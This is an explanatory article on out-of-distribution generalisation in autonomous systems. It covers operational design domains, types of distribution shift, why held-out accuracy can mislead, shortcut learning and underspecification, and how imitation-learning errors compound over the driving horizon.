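# Out-of-distribution generalisation and validation of learned models in autonomous systems

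## What counts as outside a system's design envelope?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a learned model to keep working on inputs that its training data do not adequately represent. A learned model is a component whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Autonomous systems now rely heavily on such models. These systems include robotaxis, delivery drones, household robots and other machines that sense their surroundings and act in them with little or no human direction. A system's design envelope is the set of situations that its designers considered and claim it works in. On streets and in kitchens, the system will also meet situations that nobody considered. Validation means checking that it does what people need outside the envelope as well as inside it.

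### Where the learned models sit

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a car approaching a junction, cameras and other sensors turn the scene into numbers. Perception components use those numbers to identify what matters for planning, such as a cyclist, a lane or a red light. Planning components predict how the scene could unfold and choose a course, which low-level controllers turn into steering and braking. Learned models are used in the understanding and deciding stages. Mistakes in one stage affect later ones, since a planner cannot brake for a pedestrian whom the perception component missed.

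Some machines have no separate stages. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compares a delivery drone that has distinct modules for perception, prediction, planning and control with a household robot arm that uses a single network, called a policy, to map observations to actions. When the arm drops a plate, there are no boundaries between modules at which to look for the fault.

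Developers usually build perception models by supervised learning. They collect pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a camera image and y is the correct answer, such as "stop sign", and adjust a function f until f(x) agrees with y on those pairs. They then score f on held-out test data, which come from the same source but played no part in training. The score is a fair forecast of performance in use only if the inputs in use come from the same probability distribution as the training pairs (P_test = P_train). Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, and Sinha and colleagues describe it as "often unrealistic".

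Even within the closed world, holding out test data takes care. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They split the pictures by runway, training on 22 runways and testing on 5 others, because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of the training pictures in the test set. Every picture in both sets was a synthetic image from Google Earth Studio, so a good score on the 5 runways is evidence that the network can handle new runways, but almost no evidence that it can handle new kinds of picture.

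Engineers train policies mainly in two ways. In imitation learning, they record what an expert, typically a human driver, did in each situation and fit the policy to reproduce it; this is supervised learning with the driver's action in place of y. In reinforcement learning, the policy has no expert actions to copy. It acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward r_t for taking action a_t in state s_t. The next state follows with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Both methods train the policy only on situations that the demonstrations or the simulator covered.

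### From the flight envelope to the operational design domain

The term "envelope" comes from aviation. The word history *envelope / push the outside of the envelope* (2022) quotes an explanation that the engineer W. Tye published in 1944. Earlier British practice had specified a few isolated flight conditions that a structure had to withstand. The flight envelope replaced these with a region on a diagram of acceleration against speed. Straight lines marked the highest acceleration and speed that engineers expected, and curved lines marked the stall, beyond which the wing cannot produce the load. Tye explained that two axes were enough because the loads in these manoeuvres depend mainly on acceleration and speed, while other quantities, such as pitching acceleration, matter little. The envelope therefore relies on a physical claim that the quantities left off the diagram are unimportant.

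*Structural design loads*, a US airworthiness rule in the eCFR, still requires applicants to determine the loads for every critical combination of parameters, both inside the structural design envelope and along its edges. This task is finite when the parameters are a few physical quantities that vary smoothly.

The car industry adopted the same idea as the operational design domain (ODD), a written statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE, covers restrictions on weather, place and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. The vocabulary entry in Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A vehicle at "level 5", the top of the automation scale, can drive everywhere, so its ODD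 has no limits.

According to guidance from the University of York, a developer must then demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely while the conditions hold and detects when they stop holding. The vehicle must then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by a fallback such as stopping. The detection requirement is the difficult one, because someone must first describe the boundary in terms a machine can measure.

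*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, shows how badly specifying a domain can go wrong even with two variables. Its example is a hypothetical learned component for take-off, specified for Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Too few take-off data exist for airfields below sea level, so the engineers restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and up. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a component fitted to one may have to operate at up to Mach 0.5. The component then has three domains: the specified one, a smaller one that the model's data cover, and a larger one that it meets in service.

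Kaakai and colleagues also describe a harder case, "novelty" data, meaning points that satisfy every parameter in the ODD but would have fallen outside it if its designers had thought to include one more. Road examples are easy to think of. A daylight-only, 25 mph ODD includes a street where the low winter sun shines straight into the camera. Tye could argue that the variables missing from the diagram were secondary, but nobody has a comparable argument for a city street. *What is lost when the world is modelled as a fixed set of parts?* discusses the consequences.

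### Inside the domain and still unfamiliar

Hodge and colleagues represent this as nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the learned model covers. M has gaps scattered through it, which they label B, where the model gives wrong answers on inputs it should handle.

Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. An ordinary stop sign, common in the training images, lies in M and outside the gaps, and the detector reads it correctly. A Chinese traffic sign lies in W but outside C because the designers never claimed that the car would work in China. If someone ships it there, the fault is in the use. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside C, because the car is where its makers said it could drive, but outside M, because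 the model had too few examples to learn it. This input is inside the ODD but OOD for the model, and no check of location, weather or speed would reveal it.

The last sign falls into B. Images of it were available, but the engineers chose the training settings that gave the highest overall score, and the model with that score happened not to have learned this sign. Because the score is an average over thousands of images, it can easily be high even when the model fails on one sign.

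Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no generally agreed definition of "OOD". Hodge and colleagues count both the rare sign and the gaps in B as OOD with respect to the model. Dario and colleagues use the term only for inputs unlike the training data, and call failures on familiar inputs "in-distribution errors". The narrower usage is more helpful because the rare sign needs more data, while the sign in B needs a better model or training process.

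Treating the ODD and the training distribution as nested is a simplification. Dario and colleagues point out that in principle neither has to contain the other, and their runway data are an example. They defined the ODD as a cone of positions and angles from which an aircraft might properly approach. Of the 12,212 images in a public training set, only 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside the cone, and they discarded the rest before training. A model can also generalise, which means it succeeds on inputs unlike anything in its training data, so an unfamiliar input is only a warning that the model may fail. This limits what methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time can show. *Can a system tell while running that it is outside its envelope?* covers those methods.

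The gap between C and M matters in practice when a fleet expands to a new city. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises draft UN guidance under which a new area of operation may fall within the existing ODD, without any change to the ODD, if the operator has considered the conditions there. The guidance treats areas with different traffic laws or behaviour separately. This approach is sensible for documentation, but a new city can match every line of the ODD and still have many signs, vehicles and junctions that are scarce in the training data.

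### Ways in which the data can shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. If x is an input and y is the right answer, their joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y). Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each right answer occurs, p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of each input given the answer. A shift can change one factor in either product without changing the other, so shifts can be classified by which factor changes.

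- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Engineers train a vision model on daytime images and the car drives at night. The images are darker, but what is a pedestrian by day is a pedestrian by night.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. A pedestrian detector goes to work in a country with more pedestrians, who look much like the ones in the training data.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes. An American car arrives in Britain, where the same empty two-lane road now calls for the left-hand lane.
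- Novel classes: an answer y with p(y) = 0 in training turns up in use. A detector that knows cars, cyclists and pedestrians encounters a horse-drawn carriage, and every label available to it is wrong.

Label shift changes how often pedestrians appear but not what they look like, and this changes the probability that an ambiguous image shows one. Suppose a certain blurred shape is four times as likely to arise from a pedestrian as from a roadside object. In a town where pedestrians make up 1% of the things the detector classifies, Bayes' rule gives a chance of about 4% that the shape is a person. Where they make up 20%, the chance is 50%. A model that learned the first town's class frequencies in training will greatly underestimate the chance that the same shape is a person in the second.

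It makes sense to treat novel classes separately from label shift, although Hodge and colleagues include them in it. An engineer who knows the new proportions of pedestrians and roadside objects can correct the model's outputs for the change, but this correction doesn't help with a class that had no examples in the training data.

Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues classify a US car driving in Britain as covariate shift, because vehicles, weather and road layout look different there. This is correct, but it describes only part of the change. The categories also fit less well when a policy acts on the world. For reinforcement learning, which has no labels, Hodge and colleagues distinguish changes in what the machine senses, such as nightfall, from changes in how the world responds to its actions, such as reduced tyre friction. Reduced friction can make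 a car skid even if its perception is perfect.

A model can also fail without any distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues note that even when P_test = P_train, a finite training set contains few examples of rare inputs, and the model may do badly on them.

### Checking the specification and checking the purpose

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) defines it more strictly, as providing conclusive evidence that a system is correct with respect to a given property. Someone therefore has to state the property, which is feasible for a limit on braking force. But the paper also considered the high-level competencies that the California PATH project had proposed for self-driving cars, and judged that breaking them down into formal, checkable properties seemed an insurmountable problem.

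Validation means checking that a system does what people need where they use it, including in situations the specification does not cover. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, explain why this is a harder kind of problem than verification, which compares descriptions that could in principle be written out in full. Validation involves three interdependent things: the system's purpose, the context in which it operates, and its realisation, meaning the machine that engineers actually build. In an open environment, nobody can fully describe any of them. The context has endlessly many features and keeps changing after release, the purpose includes expectations that people never state, and the machine's behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts. The features of the context that matter also depend on the machine. Metal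 structures, for example, are important to a car with radar but may be irrelevant to one without it.

Every step from the product idea to the finished system thus relies on assumptions to replace something open-ended with a finite model. If an assumption is false, the system can pass verification and still be unsafe. The take-off component of Kaakai and colleagues would be an example. Engineers could verify it perfectly up to Mach 0.4, then discover the missing requirement when a cargo aircraft took off with it.

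More testing does not necessarily help, because engineers usually derive their tests from the same simplified picture of the world as the design, as Poddey and colleagues warn. If nobody thought of low sun when writing the ODD, probably nobody will think of it when writing the test plan, and the passing tests will then appear to confirm a false assumption. Poddey and colleagues rate this "misleading argument" as worse than having no evidence. They recommend writing the assumptions down, monitoring them by means that do not share the design's limitations, and continuing validation after release. Some deviations will escape the monitors too and come to light only through serious harm. The argument is from first principles and includes no failure rates, so it does not show how often shared blind spots matter in practice.

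In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must support that claim with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft Regulation on approving such vehicles, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. The June rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, which would be largely unnecessary if trials before release could cover everything the vehicles will meet.

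## Why can a high held-out score say little about new situations?

### What the score guarantees

Suppose that a traffic-light detector is right on 99% of 10,000 held-out images. If those images are independent draws from a distribution P, the score is very good evidence of how the detector performs on P. Let e_P be its true error, meaning the probability that it is wrong on a fresh image from P, and let ê be the error measured on n test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two are more than ε apart:

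Pr(|ê − e_P| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 10,000, ε is 0.0136, so at 95% confidence the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. The bound is loose because it holds for any model and any P. When the measured error is 1%, the usual binomial approximation gives a narrower margin of about 0.2 points.

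Some reuse of the test set weakens the guarantee only slightly. If developers score 1,000 finished models on the same images and keep the best one, the margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.3. Dependence between the images weakens the guarantee more. Suppose the 10,000 images are video frames from 100 drives, and the detector is either right or wrong for the whole of a drive. The test then contains only 100 independent cases, and the margin is almost 14 points.

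The argument behind the bound has two steps. First, each test image comes from P, so the expected error on it is e_P. Second, an average of many independent terms between 0 and 1 is rarely far from its expected value. If the images in use come from a different distribution, Q, the second step still holds, and ê is still close to e_P. But the developers now need to know e_Q, and the first step doesn't connect ê to e_Q. Testing on more images from P would only make the estimate of e_P more precise.

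A small change in the inputs can double the detector's error. Suppose its error on P is 1%, and 2% of the images it receives in use show something P never produces, such as temporary lights on a trailer at roadworks. If it is wrong on half of those, its error in use is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0198, or about 2%, and about half of its errors come from the new images. A held-out sample drawn from P cannot reveal this because it contains no trailer lights, so a detector that read them perfectly could get the same score. If the operator moves the fleet to a city where trailer lights appear in 20% of the images, the error rises to almost 11%.

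Learning theory limits how much accuracy can change when the distribution changes. The classical bounds have the form |acc_P − acc_Q| ≤ d(P, Q) (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy on the Line*), where acc is accuracy and d is a distance such as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. In the trailer example d is 0.02, so the error in use can be at most 3%, but using the bound this way requires knowing d. Sinha and colleagues note that the theory ties the loss of performance to how well a classifier can tell training inputs from inputs in use. With street images from two cities, a classifier could probably do this almost every time, so the distance would be close to 1 and the bound would allow almost any error.

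### Correcting the score by reweighting

Engineers can sometimes correct a held-out score if they know how conditions in use differ from those in the test. The basic method is importance weighting, which applies under covariate shift, when only the mix of inputs changes. Each test case gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is how often input x occurs in the test data and q(x) is how often it occurs in use. If ℓ(x) is the model's expected error on x, then

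e_Q = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · ℓ(x)

so the weighted average over the test data is an unbiased estimate of the error in use.

Suppose a car will drive half its hours at night, but its detector is tested on 9,000 day images and 1,000 night images. The detector's error is 1% by day and 6% by night, so its unweighted error on the test set is 1.5%. Weighting each day image by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each night image by 0.5/0.1 = 5 gives an error of 3.5%, which is correct for the car's planned driving. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on the night images. It is only about as precise as an estimate from 3,600 unweighted images, and that number would fall to about 40 if the set had contained just ten night images.

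The method fails altogether when there are no night images. The weight for night would be 0.5/0, and there is no image to apply it to. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5, so the weighted error is 0.5%, which is half the daytime error and one-seventh of the true error. Rescaling the weights brings the estimate back to 1%, but that estimate still leaves out the half of the driving done at night.

Statisticians call this a lack of support. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it, and weighting works only if the test data's support includes everything that occurs in use. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive regression models, distinguishes sampling that covers the full domain in distorted proportions from sampling that never reaches part of it. Weights can correct only the first problem. Autonomous systems often have the second, more serious one,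 partly because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, some data are too dangerous or too expensive to collect. To estimate the error at night without night images, engineers have to make an assumption, for instance that it resembles the error at dusk, which may be sensible but is not supported by the held-out score.

### Shortcuts

A detector that does well on familiar images can do badly on unfamiliar ones, often because it learned a different rule from the one its developers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut. A shortcut works on the training data and on held-out data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from both.

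Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When they removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A held-out test from the same source cannot distinguish between these rules because they all give the right answers on it. A network that relied on counting pixels would fail a test with objects of random size.

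The rule a network learns depends on its design and training method as well as its data. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, would have prevented it from using position in this task. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model in small steps. They showed that these classifiers can come to rely on a misleading feature even in tasks so easy that one would expect them to succeed without it.

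Shortcuts also occur in serious applications. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A household robot could fail in the same way. Sinha and colleagues imagine a robot arm that identifies cooking equipment partly by the kitchen behind it, and so fails to recognise a pan on a sofa.

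More data help only if they break the link between the shortcut and the correct answer. After training on a million more photographs of cows on grass, a model could still identify cows by the grass. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. They also reported that varying colours, textures and lighting in a simulator greatly helps robot policies transfer to the real world. According to Sinha and colleagues, training larger models on larger and more diverse datasets often improves generalisation most. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen criticises a trend of assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

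### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Using the hospital as a shortcut probably raised the pneumonia classifier's score on the held-out scans. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training process is underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Some of these models may work in new situations and others may not, and developers cannot tell them apart by the held-out score alone. The model they get then depends on details such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples.

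Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. In the early weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately. For instance, β = 0.2 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does β = 0.6 with D = 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well but predict very different peaks, with about 15% of the population infectious in the first and about 1.5% in the second. More early data of the same kind would not show which version is right.

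D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and repeated its final round of training on ImageNet 30 times, changing only the random choices in that round. They ran all 80 models on stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe specific behaviour. Some used ImageNet pictures artificially damaged at the highest setting. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

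| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much as on the held-out set, and a copy's held-out score did little to predict its score on the damaged images. But the table also shows that underspecification explains only part of the loss, since most of it is common to all the copies. Every ResNet-50 did badly on ObjectNet, so choosing a different one of the 50 seeds would not have fixed the problem. The copies did differ in which ObjectNet pictures they got wrong. Two of them gave different answers on 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% for ImageNet pictures of the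 same kinds of object, although these disagreements include cases where both copies were wrong.

Two medical experiments in the same paper are closer to deploying a product in a new place. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007), though only 287 images came from the new camera. They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. All scored similarly on British patients, but their ranking on those patients was almost unrelated to their ranking on non-British patients, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

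All these models date from 2020 or earlier and their accuracies are out of date, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures. A company that retrains its pedestrian detector with a new random seed may get the same held-out score but different behaviour in fog, so it has to rerun the stress tests that the old version passed.

### When the two scores rise together

Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that a model's held-out score often predicts its score on data from a changed source. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and measured each on both kinds of data. When they plotted one score against the other, the models fell almost exactly on a line for many pairs of datasets. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a new set built in the same way, the line explained 99.7% of the variation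 (R² = 0.997). For satellite images from later years, with each model judged on its worst region of the world, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed both scores but kept the model on the same line.

The fit was poorer for animal photographs from camera traps in new locations, where R² was 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and only 0.54 for networks trained from scratch.

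The lines appear after a rescaling called the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Miller and colleagues proved that such a line arises in a simple setting with two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in many dimensions. The shift moves the clouds closer together or further apart by a factor α, widens them by a factor γ, and pushes them in a random direction that has nothing to do with the model. For any linear classifier,

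Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P)

and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 95% accuracy on held-out data gets about 87.5% after the shift, and one with 99% gets about 95%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays better.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to handle new kinds of data. Carefully done ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven collections of datasets tested. In language models, performance on familiar data seems to partly predict performance on unfamiliar data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the predicted part of models' scores on unfamiliar datasets before testing whether models that do well on one such dataset also do well on another.

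This can be reconciled with the results of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models whose held-out accuracies covered a wide range, while the 50 ResNet-50 copies all scored within a fraction of a point of one another. A linear trend can help predict how models scoring 60% and 90% will compare in new situations without helping to predict how models scoring 75.8% and 76.0% will compare. Developers choosing between their last few candidates are usually comparing scores that close.

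The line also can't be used to predict accuracy in a new city until its slope and height are known, and finding these directly takes labelled data from that city. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way around this. How often pairs of models agree with each other also tends to follow a line, and checking agreement requires no labels. Where both lines exist, the agreement line can be used in place of the accuracy line. But the method works only if the accuracy line exists, which is hard to confirm without labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still describes estimating accuracy on unlabelled, unfamiliar data as highly challenging. It criticises earlier methods for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose outputs become less reliable as the data change, and it adds a second, broadly trained model as an outside reference.

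### Where the relation breaks down

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions of their own. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting cancer, hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph the samples. Networks that scored 95% on held-out images scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital. The linear fit was also poor (R² = 0.44) when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. Their theory predicts this, because it assumes a shift that rescales the spread of the data without changing its shape.

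In those cases a high score was uninformative, but a higher score can also go with worse performance in use. Suppose that in the training data cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and in use the backgrounds are swapped. The more a model relies on the background, the better its held-out score and the worse its performance in use. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in the real-world dataset Camelyon17, although many researchers had thought they occurred only in theory. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as held-out accuracy rose.

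The differences in held-out accuracy were small, and the reversal became obvious only when the researchers added models trained with a method that pushed them to use different features. The reversal disappeared from the plot when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models with ten passes of training, which shows how earlier studies could have missed it. They found some degree of reversal in four of five further datasets.

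*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many features that are irrelevant to the answer, can also be enough to make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy in new situations negative. A model can fit a wrong label only by using something irrelevant in the input, which may do little harm until the irrelevant parts change.

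A linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar data can also hold on average but fail for a large part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the unfamiliar test data for subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. Such subsets made up half of a collection of online comments and 6% of one set of drawings.

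An algorithm that searches for images with a negative correlation will tend to find some, even in noise. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The negative correlation in the X-rays was weaker but still present when the two groups had different architectures. Images that most models got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the subsets are not just the hard cases. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but the subsets are still hard to use because a tester could not have identified them in advance. The X-ray subset contained somewhat more patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs (68% against 61%), and for most of the other datasets nobody has a reliable description of what the selected images share.

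The evidence is less clear for models with very broad training. The same study also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Without further training, their correlations on the selected images were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. This is weak evidence of robustness. The models may have seen these public datasets in training. If they had not, both sets of images were unfamiliar to them, so the comparison does not test whether performance on familiar images carries over to unfamiliar ones.

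In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading features. They show that the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when these conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show the correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuited to testing for such reliance. They recommend looking for data from natural upheavals such as a pandemic.

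This is right about what the benchmarks can test, but it doesn't show that the line is unimportant. If most changes a robotaxi meets are like the mild shifts in those benchmarks, better held-out scores will usually mean better driving. The dangerous changes are those that reverse or remove a cue the model relied on. We can't judge how common these are, because nobody has a representative sample of the changes a fleet will meet. Most of the evidence also comes from classifying single images. *How much do driving and robot policies lose when the test situation changes?* gives the results for machines that act.

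### What a held-out score is good for

A held-out score is still the easiest way to reject a bad model. A detector that misses one in ten pedestrians on familiar streets is unfit for those streets, however well it performs elsewhere. The score also shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, and whether a software update has made it worse in ordinary conditions.

Held-out accuracy is a poor way to make the final choice among good models. Teney and colleagues warn that selecting on it alone can discard the models that would have done best on unfamiliar data. It is better to keep every candidate whose score is close to the top and choose between them with stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with the same held-out score can differ widely under stress, so choosing this way need not reduce accuracy in ordinary conditions.

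The Hoeffding bound applies to whatever distribution the test cases come from, so developers can also draw them from real use. If they label a random sample of what the vehicles met last month, the bound covers last month's streets, including the trailer lights. A situation that makes up 2% of use has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 150 random cases. Estimating the error on it takes many more cases, and developers have to report that error separately, or it will be lost in the average. Next month's streets may be different, so the sampling has to continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, takes the same view of large general-purpose models and compares checking their robustness to monitoring a system that keeps changing.

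Even a fresh sample consists of recordings, so the detector's outputs don't affect which image comes next. But when a car steers slightly wrong, its cameras record a slightly different road, a problem covered in *Why do errors grow when a learned model acts on the world?*

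## Why do errors grow when a learned model acts on the world?

Suppose a driving policy steers half a degree too far to the right. The car is soon nearer the kerb than the human drivers in the training data usually were, and the policy was trained on few examples of that view. A second mistake is now more likely, and it would take the car further from the situations in the training data. The policy's own actions cause this distribution shift, so it can happen even when the street, weather and traffic are the same as in training.

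An open-loop test gives the policy recorded situations and scores the actions it proposes without carrying them out. In a closed-loop test, the actions move the car, usually in a simulator, and so change what the policy sees next. The inputs then depend on one another and do not come from the training distribution. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge the whole system in its feedback loop, not only the learned model.

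### How errors can grow with the square of the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this growth in errors can get for a policy that imitates an expert. The task has T steps, where T is called the horizon, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. In the states the expert visits, the policy disagrees with the expert at step t with probability ε_t. The average of ε_t over the T steps is ε, which is the error that a held-out test on the expert's data estimates. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. A three-part argument gives an upper limit on the extra cost of using the policy instead of the expert.

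1. While the policy has agreed with the expert at every step so far, it is in a state that the expert would also have reached. The chance that its first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. After that disagreement there is no guarantee at all, because ε covers only states that the expert visits. In the worst case, step t and every later step cost 1, which makes T − t + 1, or at most T.
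3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up over all steps gives

extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T · Tε = T²ε

Suppose ε = 0.001 and T = 200, which is 40 seconds of driving at five decisions a second. The policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, but T²ε is 40, so the expected loss could reach 40 steps, a fifth of the drive. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be Tε = 0.2 steps. Doubling the drive to 400 steps doubles Tε to 0.4 and quadruples T²ε to 160.

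The policy loses the full 40 steps only if all its mistakes fall on the first step. It then has a 0.2 probability of error on that step, so it loses a fifth of its drives from the start, though its average error is still 0.001. If the mistakes are spread evenly but none can be undone, the chance of going wrong somewhere in the 200 steps is 18% and the expected loss is about 19 steps, still more than 90 times the loss of 0.2. A policy that usually steers back after a mistake does much better, but we can't tell from a held-out score on the expert's data whether a policy does this.

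### Collecting corrections where the learner goes

The bound is so large because the policy was not trained on the states that its mistakes lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects training data in those states. The expert first demonstrates the task, and engineers train a policy on the demonstrations. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. Engineers add these pairs to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

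To see why this helps, imagine a mixed drive in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Let J_t be its expected cost, so that J_0 is the expert's cost and J_T is the learner's. Then

J_T − J_0 = Σ (J_t − J_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T

Two neighbouring mixed drives differ only in who chooses the action at step t, and in both the learner drives up to that step. Let ε_t now be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert in the states it reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the T steps. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. Each term in the sum is at most u ε_t, so the extra cost is at most uTε.

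With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the bound is 0.2 if u = 1, and 1 if u = 5. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is as large as T and the bound is 40 again. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on the expert being able to recover quickly from any single mistake. This assumption is reasonable for a car that has drifted within its lane, but not for one that has pulled out in front of a lorry. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a result that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case even when the learner can query the expert.

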